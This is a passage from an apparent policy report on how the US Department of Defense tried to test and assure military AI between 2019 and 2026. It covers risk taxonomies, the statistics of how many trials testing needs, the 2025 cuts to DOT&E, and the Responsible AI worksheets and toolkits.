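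The Defense Innovation Board had anticipated this complaint. It quoted a 2016 statement by American diplomats, who chose "appropriate" for autonomous weapons because no single level of human judgment suits them all. The right level depends on factors such as how close civilians are and how the operator controls the weapon. This is a good defense of using a flexible word in a principle that covers everything from payroll software to missiles, but a weaker one of leaving it undefined for each kind of system, since a program manager under pressure can call almost any level of supervision appropriate. Someone still had to work out what the principles required for particular uses, and the Board proposed a way to do it.

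### Sorting AI by risk

The Board attached 12 recommendations to its principles. It called for a senior committee, reporting to the Deputy Secretary, to make sure that AI projects followed the principles, and for the Department to develop benchmarks for AI performance, including comparisons with people. The recommendation that dealt most directly with speed was that the JAIC create a taxonomy of military uses of AI based on their ethical, safety and legal risks.

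The Defense Innovation Board wrote that the taxonomy should encourage "the rapid adoption of mature technologies in low-risk applications" and require "greater precaution and scrutiny" for applications that were less mature, could have worse consequences if they failed, or both. Even proven software would therefore get extra scrutiny if its failure could be dangerous.

This would speed adoption because testers have limited time. Spending less of it on scheduling software would leave more for weapons and get the scheduling software to troops sooner. The Board also advised that systems should recognize when they are outside their domain of use, but it likewise considered this less important for mature, low-risk applications.

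A made-up example shows why the use matters so much. Suppose two equally accurate programs each examine 10,000 items, of which 100 are the kind they are looking for. Each finds 95 of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900, or 198 items. About two-thirds of each program's 293 flags are therefore wrong.

If the items are helicopter parts and the program predicts which will fail, this is a good result. Mechanics do 198 unnecessary inspections but find 95 parts that were about to break. The program misses five failing parts, though routine inspections may catch those if the unit keeps doing them. The Army could reasonably start using such a program after modest testing and compare its predictions with what the mechanics find.

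If the items are vehicles seen from the air and the program is looking for enemy ones, the same accuracy could be disastrous, because two out of three flags would point at civilian vehicles. An analyst who checked every flag carefully would reject many of them, but one who had only a few seconds or trusted the software too much might not. Before anyone used the program to help choose targets, testers would need to know how often it was wrong in each kind of terrain and weather, and against decoys. They would also need to test the analyst and the software together.

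Comparing the program with human analysts, as the Defense Innovation Board suggested, would help set a standard, but a lower error rate than a person's would not be enough on its own. The Board noted that AI can make very "dumb" mistakes that a person would not, and cited an image classifier that mistook a turtle for a rifle. Troops who know what mistakes human analysts make may not think to check for errors like that.

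Mistakes in targeting are also harder to learn from than mistakes in maintenance. A mechanic can open up a part to see whether the prediction was right, but after a strike it may be impossible to establish what the vehicle was. Maintenance has a similar problem if mechanics throw away every flagged part without examining it, because they never learn which ones would have kept working.

These examples are easy to place in a taxonomy, but many others would not be, because the risk depends on how people use the software. The maintenance program is low-risk while it supplements inspections, but it becomes safety-critical if the unit cancels them to save money, since any of the five missed parts could bring down a helicopter. The Board recognized that predictive maintenance software might replace human judgment as well as assist it. Conversely, the targeting program would be fairly harmless if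 analysts used it only to sort old video for a training course.

A classification would therefore need updating whenever the use changed. The Board's ideas on traceability would help with this. It suggested that some systems might need records of who used them and for what purpose, to limit harm from "off-label use," meaning use for something other than the approved job. It also cited "undeclared consumers," which are systems that use another system's output without that system's developers knowing. For example, a low-risk mapping tool's output could end up feeding a targeting system.

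The Board did not address the incentive to assign the low-risk label too readily. A program manager with a deadline would want that label, and the JAIC, which would have drawn up the categories, was responsible for speeding up adoption.

There is little sign that the JAIC ever built the taxonomy. It does not appear to have published one before the Pentagon replaced the JAIC in 2022, though it may have had an internal one. On March 5, 2020, the Board's executive director, Colleen Laughlin, updated members on their past recommendations, which she said the Board had "no authority to implement." According to the transcript in the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020), she reported that the Secretary had approved principles based on the Board's and that the JAIC would lead the work of putting them into practice. She did not mention the taxonomy, but that proves little, since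 the Department had adopted the principles only ten days earlier.

The Department kept the idea of matching testing to risk in its 2024 instruction on operational testing, but planners do this separately for each program. A shared taxonomy would have let program managers see at the outset which category their project fell into, and made it harder for two programs with the same risks to get very different amounts of testing.

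### The 2020 data strategy

Later in 2020, the Department published a strategy for the data that AI and other software depend on. Its vision was an organization that uses data "at speed and scale" for operational advantage and greater efficiency. At the time, much of the military's data was in systems that could not easily exchange it, so a developer might spend months obtaining maintenance records that another office already had. Making data easier to find and share would speed up AI projects without reducing testing.

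The Department also wanted data to be fit for purpose and trustworthy enough for people to rely on when making decisions. It made ethics a guiding principle for how its staff collect, use and store data.

For machine learning, these conditions apply before testing begins. The truck detector's desert photographs were accurate but unfit for training software to work in a forest. Finding such a mismatch at the start costs less than finding it in an operational test. Trustworthiness matters because an enemy who can plant misleading examples in the training data can corrupt the software. The Defense Innovation Board had listed this attack, called data poisoning, among the weaknesses of machine learning.

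In its discussion of traceability, the Board had also described a practical way to check a dataset's fitness. Each dataset would come with a "datasheet" recording how and when people collected the data, what they assumed, how they cleaned and labeled it, and which uses it suits. Writing a datasheet delays the first project a little but should save time on later ones, because their developers can rule out unsuitable data without investigating it themselves.

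The ethical condition is most relevant to data about people. The Board warned that promotion software could learn from biased historical records. It cited an experimental hiring program that Amazon abandoned. The program had been trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and it favored men. Old promotion records could be complete, secure and easy to share, and still be a bad basis for future promotions.

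Speed and scale make these checks more important, because a labeling error in one shared dataset can affect every program that trains on it. The Board had warned that if the military kept feeding new data into its models without enough automatic checking, it risked "aggregating errors" across its applications. The data strategy set no minimum standard for data used to train models. The Department left the services and its other components to write their own plans to carry out the strategy, so how much a dataset was checked would depend on who owned it.

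## Whether testing could keep up, 2019 to 2026

Better data would have made military AI easier to test, but the Pentagon also needed people, methods and time to test it. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, Congress ordered a study of the Department's AI work. In December 2018, Jack Shanahan of the JAIC asked the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, for an independent assessment.

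### What RAND found in 2019

For *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues relied mainly on 102 interviews: 59 in the Department, nine in other federal agencies, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They also wrote six historical case studies and reviewed the technical literature. They did not test any AI systems, so their findings on testing are largely expert opinion. But military researchers, companies and academics gave them much the same answer.

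Tarraf and colleagues judged that existing methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications," especially where a failure could kill someone. Engineers had two main ways to check a safety-critical control system. They could try to prove mathematically that it would stay within certain limits, but such proofs rarely work for large systems. They could also run many simulations, but they lacked a good theory of how much confidence the results justified. Either method could leave out something important about the real world. The report called verification and validation of machine learning "largely uncharted territory," and none of the Pentagon researchers interviewed for it could predict which approach would eventually work.

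Commercial test results did not fill the gap, because companies often measure the wrong thing for military purposes. A commercial search engine aims for high precision, the share of its results that are relevant. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images cares more about recall, the share of all the launchers that the software finds. If there are 100 launchers and the software flags 40 objects, 38 of them correctly, a vendor could truthfully advertise 95 percent precision even though the software missed 62 launchers.

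The RAND team also sorted military AI into three overlapping groups, much as the Defense Innovation Board wanted the JAIC to do. It considered how well the Department controlled the setting, how much data and computing power it had, how fast decisions had to come and how bad a failure would be. The team thought "enterprise" AI, such as personnel software, could be in wide use within five years. "Mission-support" AI, such as Project Maven, would take five to ten years, and "operational" AI, in systems such as Patriot air defense, would take more than ten. Individual systems might arrive sooner.

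RAND recommended that the Department work with industry and universities to advance the science of testing and budget for testing in every AI project it funds. Danielle Tarraf, the lead author, told FedScoop that many applications "are not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems." Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, called the study "a thorough and thoughtful critique," MeriTalk reported. He said the Department would use it to plan the "multi-generational task of accelerating the fielding" of AI.

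### How many trials it takes

Part of the difficulty is statistical and would remain even if testers understood the software perfectly. If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1-p)^n. A system that fails on average once in 100 uses will therefore complete 100 trials without a failure about 37 percent of the time, so a clean record in 100 trials is weak evidence that a system is more reliable than that.

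To show that a system's failure rate, p, is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a worse system would probably have failed at least once. The usual standard is 95 percent confidence, which means that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 percent chance of completing all n trials without a failure. This requires 0.999^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or 2,994.2. Testers therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. When the limit on p is small, the number of trials needed is always close to 3 divided by that limit.

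| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 8 years |

A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials and so not passing the test. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure, but then they need about 4,740 trials.

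The testing burden is heaviest for rare, serious failures. If a truck detector misses one truck in 20, a few hundred labeled photographs will reveal it, and a computer can process them in minutes. But a missile-defense program that needs real targets may manage only a few trials a month.

The trials also have to resemble actual use. If 5 percent of the 2,995 trials took place in snow, those 150 trials alone could only rule out a failure rate above about 2 percent, which is the relevant figure for a unit that spends the winter in Norway. Testing each of the 400 combinations of terrain, season, time of day and camouflage to the 1 in 1,000 standard would take about 1.2 million trials. Testers can reduce the number of trials by assuming that results in similar conditions are related, but the truck detector failed in the forest because its developers had made that kind of assumption.

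The number of independent trials can also be smaller than it looks. Three thousand video frames from one flight over one road are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever confuses the software in the first frame will probably confuse it in the next. In a war, the probability of failure is not fixed, because an enemy who learns what fools the software will use it as often as possible. Even a very long record without failures on a test range may therefore not predict much.

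A new version of the model weakens the evidence further. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that systems in the field might need retraining every few days or even hours. In practice, most of the old behavior usually carries over, so 2,995 clean trials of the old model still provide some evidence about the new one, but someone has to justify how much. Strictly speaking, they provide none if nobody knows what the retraining changed. A program that runs ten trials a day and releases a new model every 30 days can test each version 300 times. If none fails, that is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but far too few to rule out 1 in 1,000.

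### Ways to reduce the burden

Regression testing is the least expensive way to help testers keep up. Testers run the new model on stored cases that the old one handled correctly and look for worse results. If the two models disagree on 40 of 3,000 images, experts can concentrate on those 40. But the stored cases cover only conditions someone has already thought of. Developers who see them can also train the model to pass, so testers have to keep some secret. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) says that a test set should also be representative and large enough for statistically meaningful results.

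Simulation can supply thousands of trials overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. But a detector that finds every simulated truck may have learned to recognize the simulator's trucks rather than real ones, so testers need some real trials to check the simulated ones. In January 2025, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) described research for the Pentagon on statistical methods for combining results from contractor, developmental and operational tests. This would avoid wasting evidence, provided the tests are similar enough to compare.

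Another option is run-time monitoring, in which a separate program or a person watches the system in use and steps in when something goes wrong. On paper, the savings are large. Suppose testers show that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, which takes 299 clean trials, and that the monitor misses fewer than one failure in ten, which takes 29 failures caught in a row. Together these imply fewer than one uncaught failure in 1,000 uses, after 328 trials instead of 2,995. (The confidence in the combined result is somewhat lower, at least 90 percent instead of 95.)

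But the testers need 29 failures to test the monitor on. If the system fails once in 100 uses, they would have to run it about 2,900 times to collect them, which would use up almost all the savings. They can cause failures on purpose instead, but a monitor that catches staged failures may miss natural ones.

Tarraf and colleagues at RAND also objected to relying on monitoring, which several people in industry had suggested as a practical alternative to verification and validation. They argued that monitoring works only if someone can detect the problem early enough, the consequences are manageable, and the system can be taken offline. A company can meet these conditions with a faulty recommendation program, but a ship's crew under missile attack may not be able to switch off its defenses.

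The last option is to use the system in fewer conditions. Limiting the truck detector to the desert in daylight would cut the 400 combinations to 60 (one type of terrain, four seasons, three times of day and five types of camouflage), with the same number of trials for each. The Army then couldn't use the detector in a forest and would need some way to stop units from trying. This is probably the most dependable of the four methods, because it excludes untested conditions instead of estimating how the system would behave in them, but it is also the one that commanders in a hurry are least likely to welcome.

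### Testing as a way to go faster

In 2020, Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, made a case for more testing that could appeal to those commanders. She wrote a report with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz for WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarized it in *Building Trust Through Testing*. According to the summary, the three argued that a robust test system is crucial to increasing trust in AI and therefore to deploying it sooner. They wanted the Department to adapt its testing processes, policies, research and infrastructure. CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* reported that Jane Pinelis of the JAIC joined them at the launch, where the speakers discussed the need for modern test infrastructure.

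They argue that delay does not end when a system reaches the troops. If soldiers think software is unreliable, they leave it switched off, and the months saved on testing are wasted. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) made the same point about newer AI models in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, writing that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then bypass it.

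However, people can also trust untested software too much. Kane and Chaudhry warned about this too, because chatbots can give wrong answers in fluent prose with precise coordinates. Where operators believe whatever the software produces, testing makes the system safer but does not speed up adoption, at least until a serious accident. The argument that testing speeds adoption by building trust therefore holds only for skeptical users, although credulous users are in more danger.

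The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise it and the president, reached a similar view of the test system in its March 2021 final report. It wrote that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed" to minimize performance problems and unanticipated outcomes, as quoted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The Commission recommended that every military service make testing "a continuous part of requirements specification, development, deployment, training, and maintenance."

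Continuous testing suits a product that keeps changing, because each version gets some scrutiny and testers can find faults while they are cheap to fix. But testers who work beside the developers every week, rather than testing once at the end, may start to share their deadlines and blind spots, so someone outside the team still needs to check the work.

The National Academies study was narrower. The Department of the Air Force had asked for advice on its own systems, and one of the committee's tasks was to compare the department's test methods with those of commercial industry. The committee wrote that companies had developed ways of testing AI alongside the AI itself, for products such as autonomous vehicles and chatbots. It also cautioned that military systems are "more complex, consequential, and subject to more regulation," so the Air Force could borrow from companies' methods but not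 simply copy them.

The National Academies committee also described the difficulty of testing future weapons, which will mix old equipment without AI, old equipment with AI "bolted on," and new equipment built with AI from the start, all operating at the same time. It wanted testers to consider the "cascading effects" of several such systems interacting, much like the "emergent effects" in the 2018 AI strategy. Old equipment adds its own problems, since a 20-year-old targeting computer, for example, may have no way to show that a newly added truck detector has low confidence in a detection.

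### The frameworks, tools and manuals

The Pentagon responded to this advice mostly with methods and guidance. The JAIC had its own test staff, and its successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), started the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program to give test teams shared software tools. Such tools save each program from writing its own code to measure accuracy or deliberately degrade images.

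FAA's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a set of slides from August 2022, shows the approach that military testers were developing. The slides propose "smaller, but more frequent tests" that build up to the final operational test, instead of relying on that one large test. Each would stress one aspect of the mission in several environments and against a variety of threats. Another slide lists what can go wrong between people and software, including too much or too little trust, inattention and "off-label" use. Spreading the tests over the whole development period helps with the 300 days in the table, but only if the model doesn't change too much between tests.

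DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, made AI one of its strategic priorities. In 2023 it named AI and "speed to field" among the forces shaping its work, and its goals included testing "weapon systems built to change over time" and accelerating "the delivery of weapons that work," according to a DOT&E presentation. Its leaders evidently thought they could pursue both speed and assurance.

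These efforts led to the December 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual requires independent test data, which addresses the reuse of test cases described above, and testing after a system enters service, which addresses the problem of new model versions. But it could not supply the test ranges, data and staff needed to meet these requirements.

Two months later, the Department of Defense published *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the guidebook for testing during development. Christopher Collins, the director responsible for developmental testing, wrote in the foreword that testing in areas such as "calibrated trust, emergent behavior, and human-machine teaming" would be critical to avoiding costly rework. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its record warrants. Collins's office at the department continues to describe the methods and tools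 for assessing AI as "still emerging."

Outside reviewers thought the Department still needed to improve. In March 2025, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called for test processes "that match the pace of technological advancement" in a report announced by CNAS (2025). In April 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, including which test requirements to put in contracts. The auditors had looked closely at only four Pentagon purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, but officials confirmed that no policy required them to collect such lessons. A program manager writing a test clause may therefore have no easy way to learn that another office's clause failed.

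### The 2025 cut to DOT&E

On May 27, 2025, five months after the manual came out, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. He justified them in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Department's "ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems." He estimated savings of $300 million a year. DefenseScoop reported that the office could keep 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. Hegseth also ended its contractor support.

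Accounts of the earlier staffing differ because some count posts and others count people. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. By any of these counts, the office lost well over half its civilians.

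DOT&E later recovered some of them, and by January 2026 it had 45 authorized civilian posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber program was back to nine posts, one fewer than before the cut, but the land warfare unit, which had been cut from 19 posts to four, had regained only one. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the reorganization also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by its name, that directorate had the most direct responsibility in DOT&E for new test methods, including those for AI.

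The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. For the previous four years it had stayed between 237 and 266. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed its oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about two before the cut to almost four in January 2026, without counting the lost contractors.

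Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, told GAO that they now had more programs, programs in fields they did not know well, or both. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls." They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended. These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its staff, and GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the staff cut. But a missed fault might take years to show up, and the missing paperwork would make it harder to trace.

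The services' own test agencies run the trials, so the cut did not directly reduce how many took place. It reduced the Pentagon's ability to notice when a service had run too few trials or made them too easy. The risk is greatest for programs on the "middle tier," a purchasing route for fielding equipment quickly. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to watch more of these programs. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110, and its staff worried that the services might use the route to avoid legally required tests.

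Members of Congress objected from the start. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging." In October 2025, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross warned that the cut put oversight of about $74.5 billion in public money at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The objections had some effect on the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, in which Congress required the Secretary to request enough money each year for DOT&E to do its duties. Congress also directed the office to report on the effects of the reorganization, but the report was overdue as of May 2026.

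On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. POGO replied that the reports were unclassified and that removing them appeared to break federal law. It also found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the site on August 17, which makes the security explanation hard to believe.

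In an August 12 letter, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also asked for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate, which the Department had not made public. According to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor, one of the defense bills for fiscal 2027 includes a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, whose senior rank the reorganization had eliminated. DOT&E told GAO in June that it was analyzing its workforce and workload, so the figure of 45 posts may change again.

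### Bottleneck or missing capacity

Hegseth's order rests on the view that testing is a bottleneck. He stated the general principle in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Department should accept a greater chance of buying flawed equipment because waiting for it puts troops in more danger. This makes sense when the old equipment is bad and troops can notice the flaw and work around it, but much less sense when the flaw appears only in combat, because the acquisition risk then becomes an operational one.

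Complaints that testers slow programs down predate military AI. By June 2011, the Pentagon's acquisition chief had asked an independent team to investigate claims that testers imposed unnecessary requirements, cost and delay, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011). The team found no significant evidence that they typically did. Programs often fall behind for other reasons, and the problems become visible when a test fails.

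There is better evidence that the Pentagon organizes its testing badly. In December 2025, GAO reported that the Pentagon's test policies lagged behind leading practices in product development. It made 13 recommendations, including bringing in testers while a program is still planning its purchases, testing in short, repeated cycles, and using "digital twins" (detailed computer models of a system). These changes could save time without reducing the evidence that testing produces. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By the time of Warren and Norcross's letter, it had not carried out any of the 13.

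The other view is that the Department never paid for enough testing. RAND advised that every AI project should have a test budget, which implies that many did not. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this changed because, as Tarraf and colleagues noted, the Pentagon's budgets do not separate out AI that is a small part of a larger platform. But the low coverage of middle-tier programs and the lost posts at DOT&E suggest a shortage of people. Some members of Congress seem to agree, since the House Armed Services Committee proposed regional test hubs and a central repository of facilities that could test weapons and new technology.

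Both views are partly right, because a test campaign takes time both for waiting and for running trials. The Department can safely cut the time spent waiting for meetings, signatures and a place on the schedule, because it adds no evidence. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization of DOT&E had streamlined some processes. The Department can shorten the time spent running trials only by running more of them at once, which takes more ranges, simulators and staff, or by accepting weaker evidence. Cutting the office that reviews the evidence can reduce the waiting, but it doesn't make the trials faster.

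By 2026 the second kind mattered more, because the Pentagon was adopting general-purpose AI models. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May it increased the number of companies approved to supply such models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or infrastructure to evaluate the models. Under a January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive test requirements not set by law.

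Careful testing of one new model from one company on that schedule would take roughly 15 experts working full-time for a month. This estimate assumes that staff want to use the model for 50 kinds of work and that testers want to rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 100 for each. Testers would need 299 answers without a serious error for each kind of work, or 14,950 in total. The model can produce these in a few hours, but someone who knows the subject has to check them. At ten minutes per answer, checking would take about 2,500 hours.

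## Responsible AI as a way to move faster, 2021 to 2026

In 2020 Flournoy and her co-authors argued that testing speeds adoption because people use software they trust. The Pentagon began to build a policy on that argument in 2021. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks called the policy Responsible AI, and GAO describes its goal as "speeding AI adoption while adhering to lawful and ethical principles."

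The argument depends on two claims. One is that good practice, including testing, gives commanders and operators a reason to trust an AI system. The other is that people who trust a system start using it sooner and use it more. If both are true, speed and assurance mostly stop conflicting, and a commander in a hurry should want more testing. If either is false, assurance still delays adoption and needs some other justification.

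### Hicks's memorandum of May 2021

Hicks signed the founding memorandum on May 26, 2021. In it, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the five ethical principles and applied them to AI "of any scale," in both business software and weapons. Hicks wrote that a "trusted ecosystem" improves military capabilities and "builds confidence with end-users, warfighters, and the American public."

That supports the claim about trust, but Hicks did not write that trust would speed up the adoption of AI. The memorandum mentions accelerating something twice, and both times it is the adoption of Responsible AI practices. A military service could adopt all of these practices and still field its software later than before.

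The memorandum set out six "foundational tenets." The last column below applies them to the truck detector and is only an illustration.

| Tenet | What Hicks asked for | What it could mean for the truck detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Oversight and accountability in each component and across the Department | The Army names an office that answers for the detector |
| Warfighter trust | Training, and a test framework that includes monitoring and user feedback | Analysts learn that it fails under trees, and can report misses |
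| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and policies for managing risk from purchase onward | The contract pays for retraining and retesting |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in "all applicable AI requirements" | The requirement states a maximum miss rate for each type of terrain |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with universities, companies and allies | An ally shares its woodland photographs |
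| Workforce | Staff with training in Responsible AI | The program office hires someone who can question the vendor's results |

The tenet on requirements could have helped testers the most, because they need a detailed rule before they can fail a system. Hicks wanted it to cover the joint requirements approved by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers that decides what new equipment must be able to do. If that council approves a maximum miss rate in forests, a tester who measures a higher one can cite an official standard. But the tenet covered only "applicable" requirements, and someone had to decide which those were.

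Under the heading of warfighter trust, Hicks asked for AI that is both "trusted and trustworthy," meaning that its users believe it works and that it does work. Her test framework was meant to achieve both, partly through "algorithm confidence metrics," the scores that a program attaches to its own answers. An analyst can use such a score if the detector is right about 90 percent of the time when its score is 90 percent. In the forest, the detector can attach high scores to wrong answers, which would lead analysts to trust it when they should not.

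The JAIC was to coordinate all this through a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels, Navy captains and civilians of similar rank. They came from the services, the Joint Staff, the general counsel's office, the inspector general's office, DOT&E and about ten other offices. Hicks gave the council 150 days to finish a detailed plan, which made it due on October 23, 2021. The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* is dated June 2022, about eight months later. By then the JAIC was being replaced by the CDAO, which Hicks had ordered created in December 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

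The JAIC and the working council could write plans, train people and report on progress, but Hicks did not give them power to stop a deployment.

### The 2022 Pathway and its 64 tasks

In the Pathway, the Department made trust the goal of Responsible AI and warned that without trust, troops and their leaders would not use AI effectively. As GAO summarizes the reasoning, Responsible AI would make systems more accurate and people less hesitant to rely on them, and "thereby speed AI adoption."

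The Pathway has 64 lines of effort, or tasks, grouped under the six tenets and assigned to particular offices. The CDAO was to write guidance and policy, while the services and other components did most of the work and had to find the money and staff for it. One of the first tasks they finished was appointing or hiring a Responsible AI lead in each component.

Another early task was agreeing on terms. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* calls standard language and definitions "foundational" and argues that ethical principles alone are not enough to guide development, purchasing and operations. If the Army and the Navy measure "robustness" differently, neither can rely on the other's test results, and each may have to pay to run the same trial.

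The Pathway adopted the testing framework that Hicks had ordered under warfighter trust. Testers did not get binding rules until December 2024, when the Department issued its manual on testing AI-enabled systems, more than three and a half years after Hicks's memorandum.

The working council also had to set up a way for people to report problems. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had a seat on the council, said its role was creating standard documents and "establishing structures for reporting and managing RAI [Responsible AI] issues as they arise." Such reports can save time as well as prevent accidents. If an Army unit finds that a detector misses trucks under camouflage netting, a Marine unit with the same software can learn this from a report instead of in the field.

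The CDAO's main product for assessing risk was Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, hosted on a Pentagon website for AI purchasing. It opens with a statement by Hicks that America intends to win its competition with China "not in spite of our values, but because of them." Project teams use the toolkit to write "Statements of Concern," one or two sentences each, and estimate how likely each problem is and how much it would matter. A statement for the truck detector might read, "Misses vehicles under tree cover; likely in Europe; could expose troops to attack." The team then tracks the concern for as long as the system exists.

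Under Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the team checks before deployment whether it has dealt with its concerns, and returns to the earliest stages of the project if it has not. The overview also covers whether the team and the vendor have budgeted for monitoring, retraining and user training, which are the costs a program manager in a hurry is most likely to leave out.

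Tradewind AI's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* includes the question "Who decides when to deactivate the system?" It is good to settle this before an emergency, but the project team supplies the answer and could name the program manager, who has a deadline to meet. The toolkit also includes a reminder that an official must grant an authority to operate. That official can refuse, but mainly on grounds of network security.

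Commanders, procurement officials and weapons lawyers could also reject a system under their existing powers. Responsible AI gave them better information for that decision, but does not seem to have given anyone a new power to refuse.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit had started earlier and on a smaller scale. In March 2020, a month after Esper adopted the ethical principles, it began working them into its prototype contracts. In November 2021, it published guidelines written with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action," according to VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

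The DIU guidelines are a set of worksheets for vendors and officials, covering three stages. In planning, the team defines the task, chooses measures of success and records how well the present method works as a baseline. Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021) explains that the team also asks who might be harmed and how to avoid that harm. In development, engineers write and evaluate the code in repeated rounds. In deployment, officials and contractors use the system on the real problem and have to monitor how it performs.

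The Unit's training workshop used an imaginary fleet of pizza delivery drones. A team might measure the share of pizzas that arrive hot within 30 minutes and compare the drones with the existing scooter riders. It would list pedestrians and airline passengers among the people at risk. If the scooters already deliver 97 percent of pizzas on time, the team may decide the drones are not worth pursuing.

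A baseline can therefore save a lot of time by leading a team to end a weak project before building anything. VentureBeat also quotes one of the co-authors on uses of AI that cannot be deployed responsibly. Identifying such uses during planning wastes the least work.

Eleven vendors tried the worksheets in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* estimates that the worksheet for each of the three stages took roughly two to six hours, or six to 18 hours in total. That is far less than the 2,500 hours it could take to check one chatbot properly. But each project also had a program manager, a technical expert and help from a dedicated Responsible AI team. Even with that support, the Unit called the demand for staff "considerable". It thought its own supply of experts had been essential, and many military program offices lack one.

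Vendors that understood the Responsible AI requirements well also tended to do better work overall. The Unit concluded that a vendor's plans for Responsible AI could help officials choose between bidders. That is reasonable, but the correlation comes from 11 vendors and does not show that filling in the worksheets made anyone faster, since good engineers would probably have done well without them.

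Several other observations in the review make the worksheets look like a weaker source of trust. Some vendors gave answers too short for anyone to judge whether the project complied. The Unit also wrote that a successful process "does not mean that issues have been resolved," only that the team has raised and documented them. This rule makes sense because vendors who expect a penalty for admitting a fault will hide it. But a commander who hears that a system "went through the Responsible AI process" could easily assume the faults were fixed.

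The Pentagon often lacked both the people and the tools to monitor a vendor's system after deployment and relied on the vendor to do it. The offices buying the software rarely set aside money for monitoring. As far as the Unit knew, nobody in the defense establishment had yet audited an AI system in use.

The Unit also reported that there was "no systematic way" to decide how much Responsible AI work a project needed, and asked the CDAO for a simple tool to screen projects by risk. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended a risk taxonomy for much the same purpose in 2019, but three years later the Unit, which regularly bought AI, evidently still had nothing like it to use.

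### When testing builds trust

Whether testing speeds adoption depends on how much the results change people's minds. Suppose a program could give its software to 100 units after six months, and 30 of them would use it. With four more months of testing, 70 would. By month 13, both approaches would have produced 210 unit-months of use (30 units for seven months, or 70 units for three). After that, the tested version would have more total use, so in this case Hicks's supporters are right that testing speeds adoption.

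But if 60 units would have used the untested software anyway, the tested version would catch up only in month 34. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the software at least once. Nobody appears to have measured which case is more typical of the Pentagon's systems.

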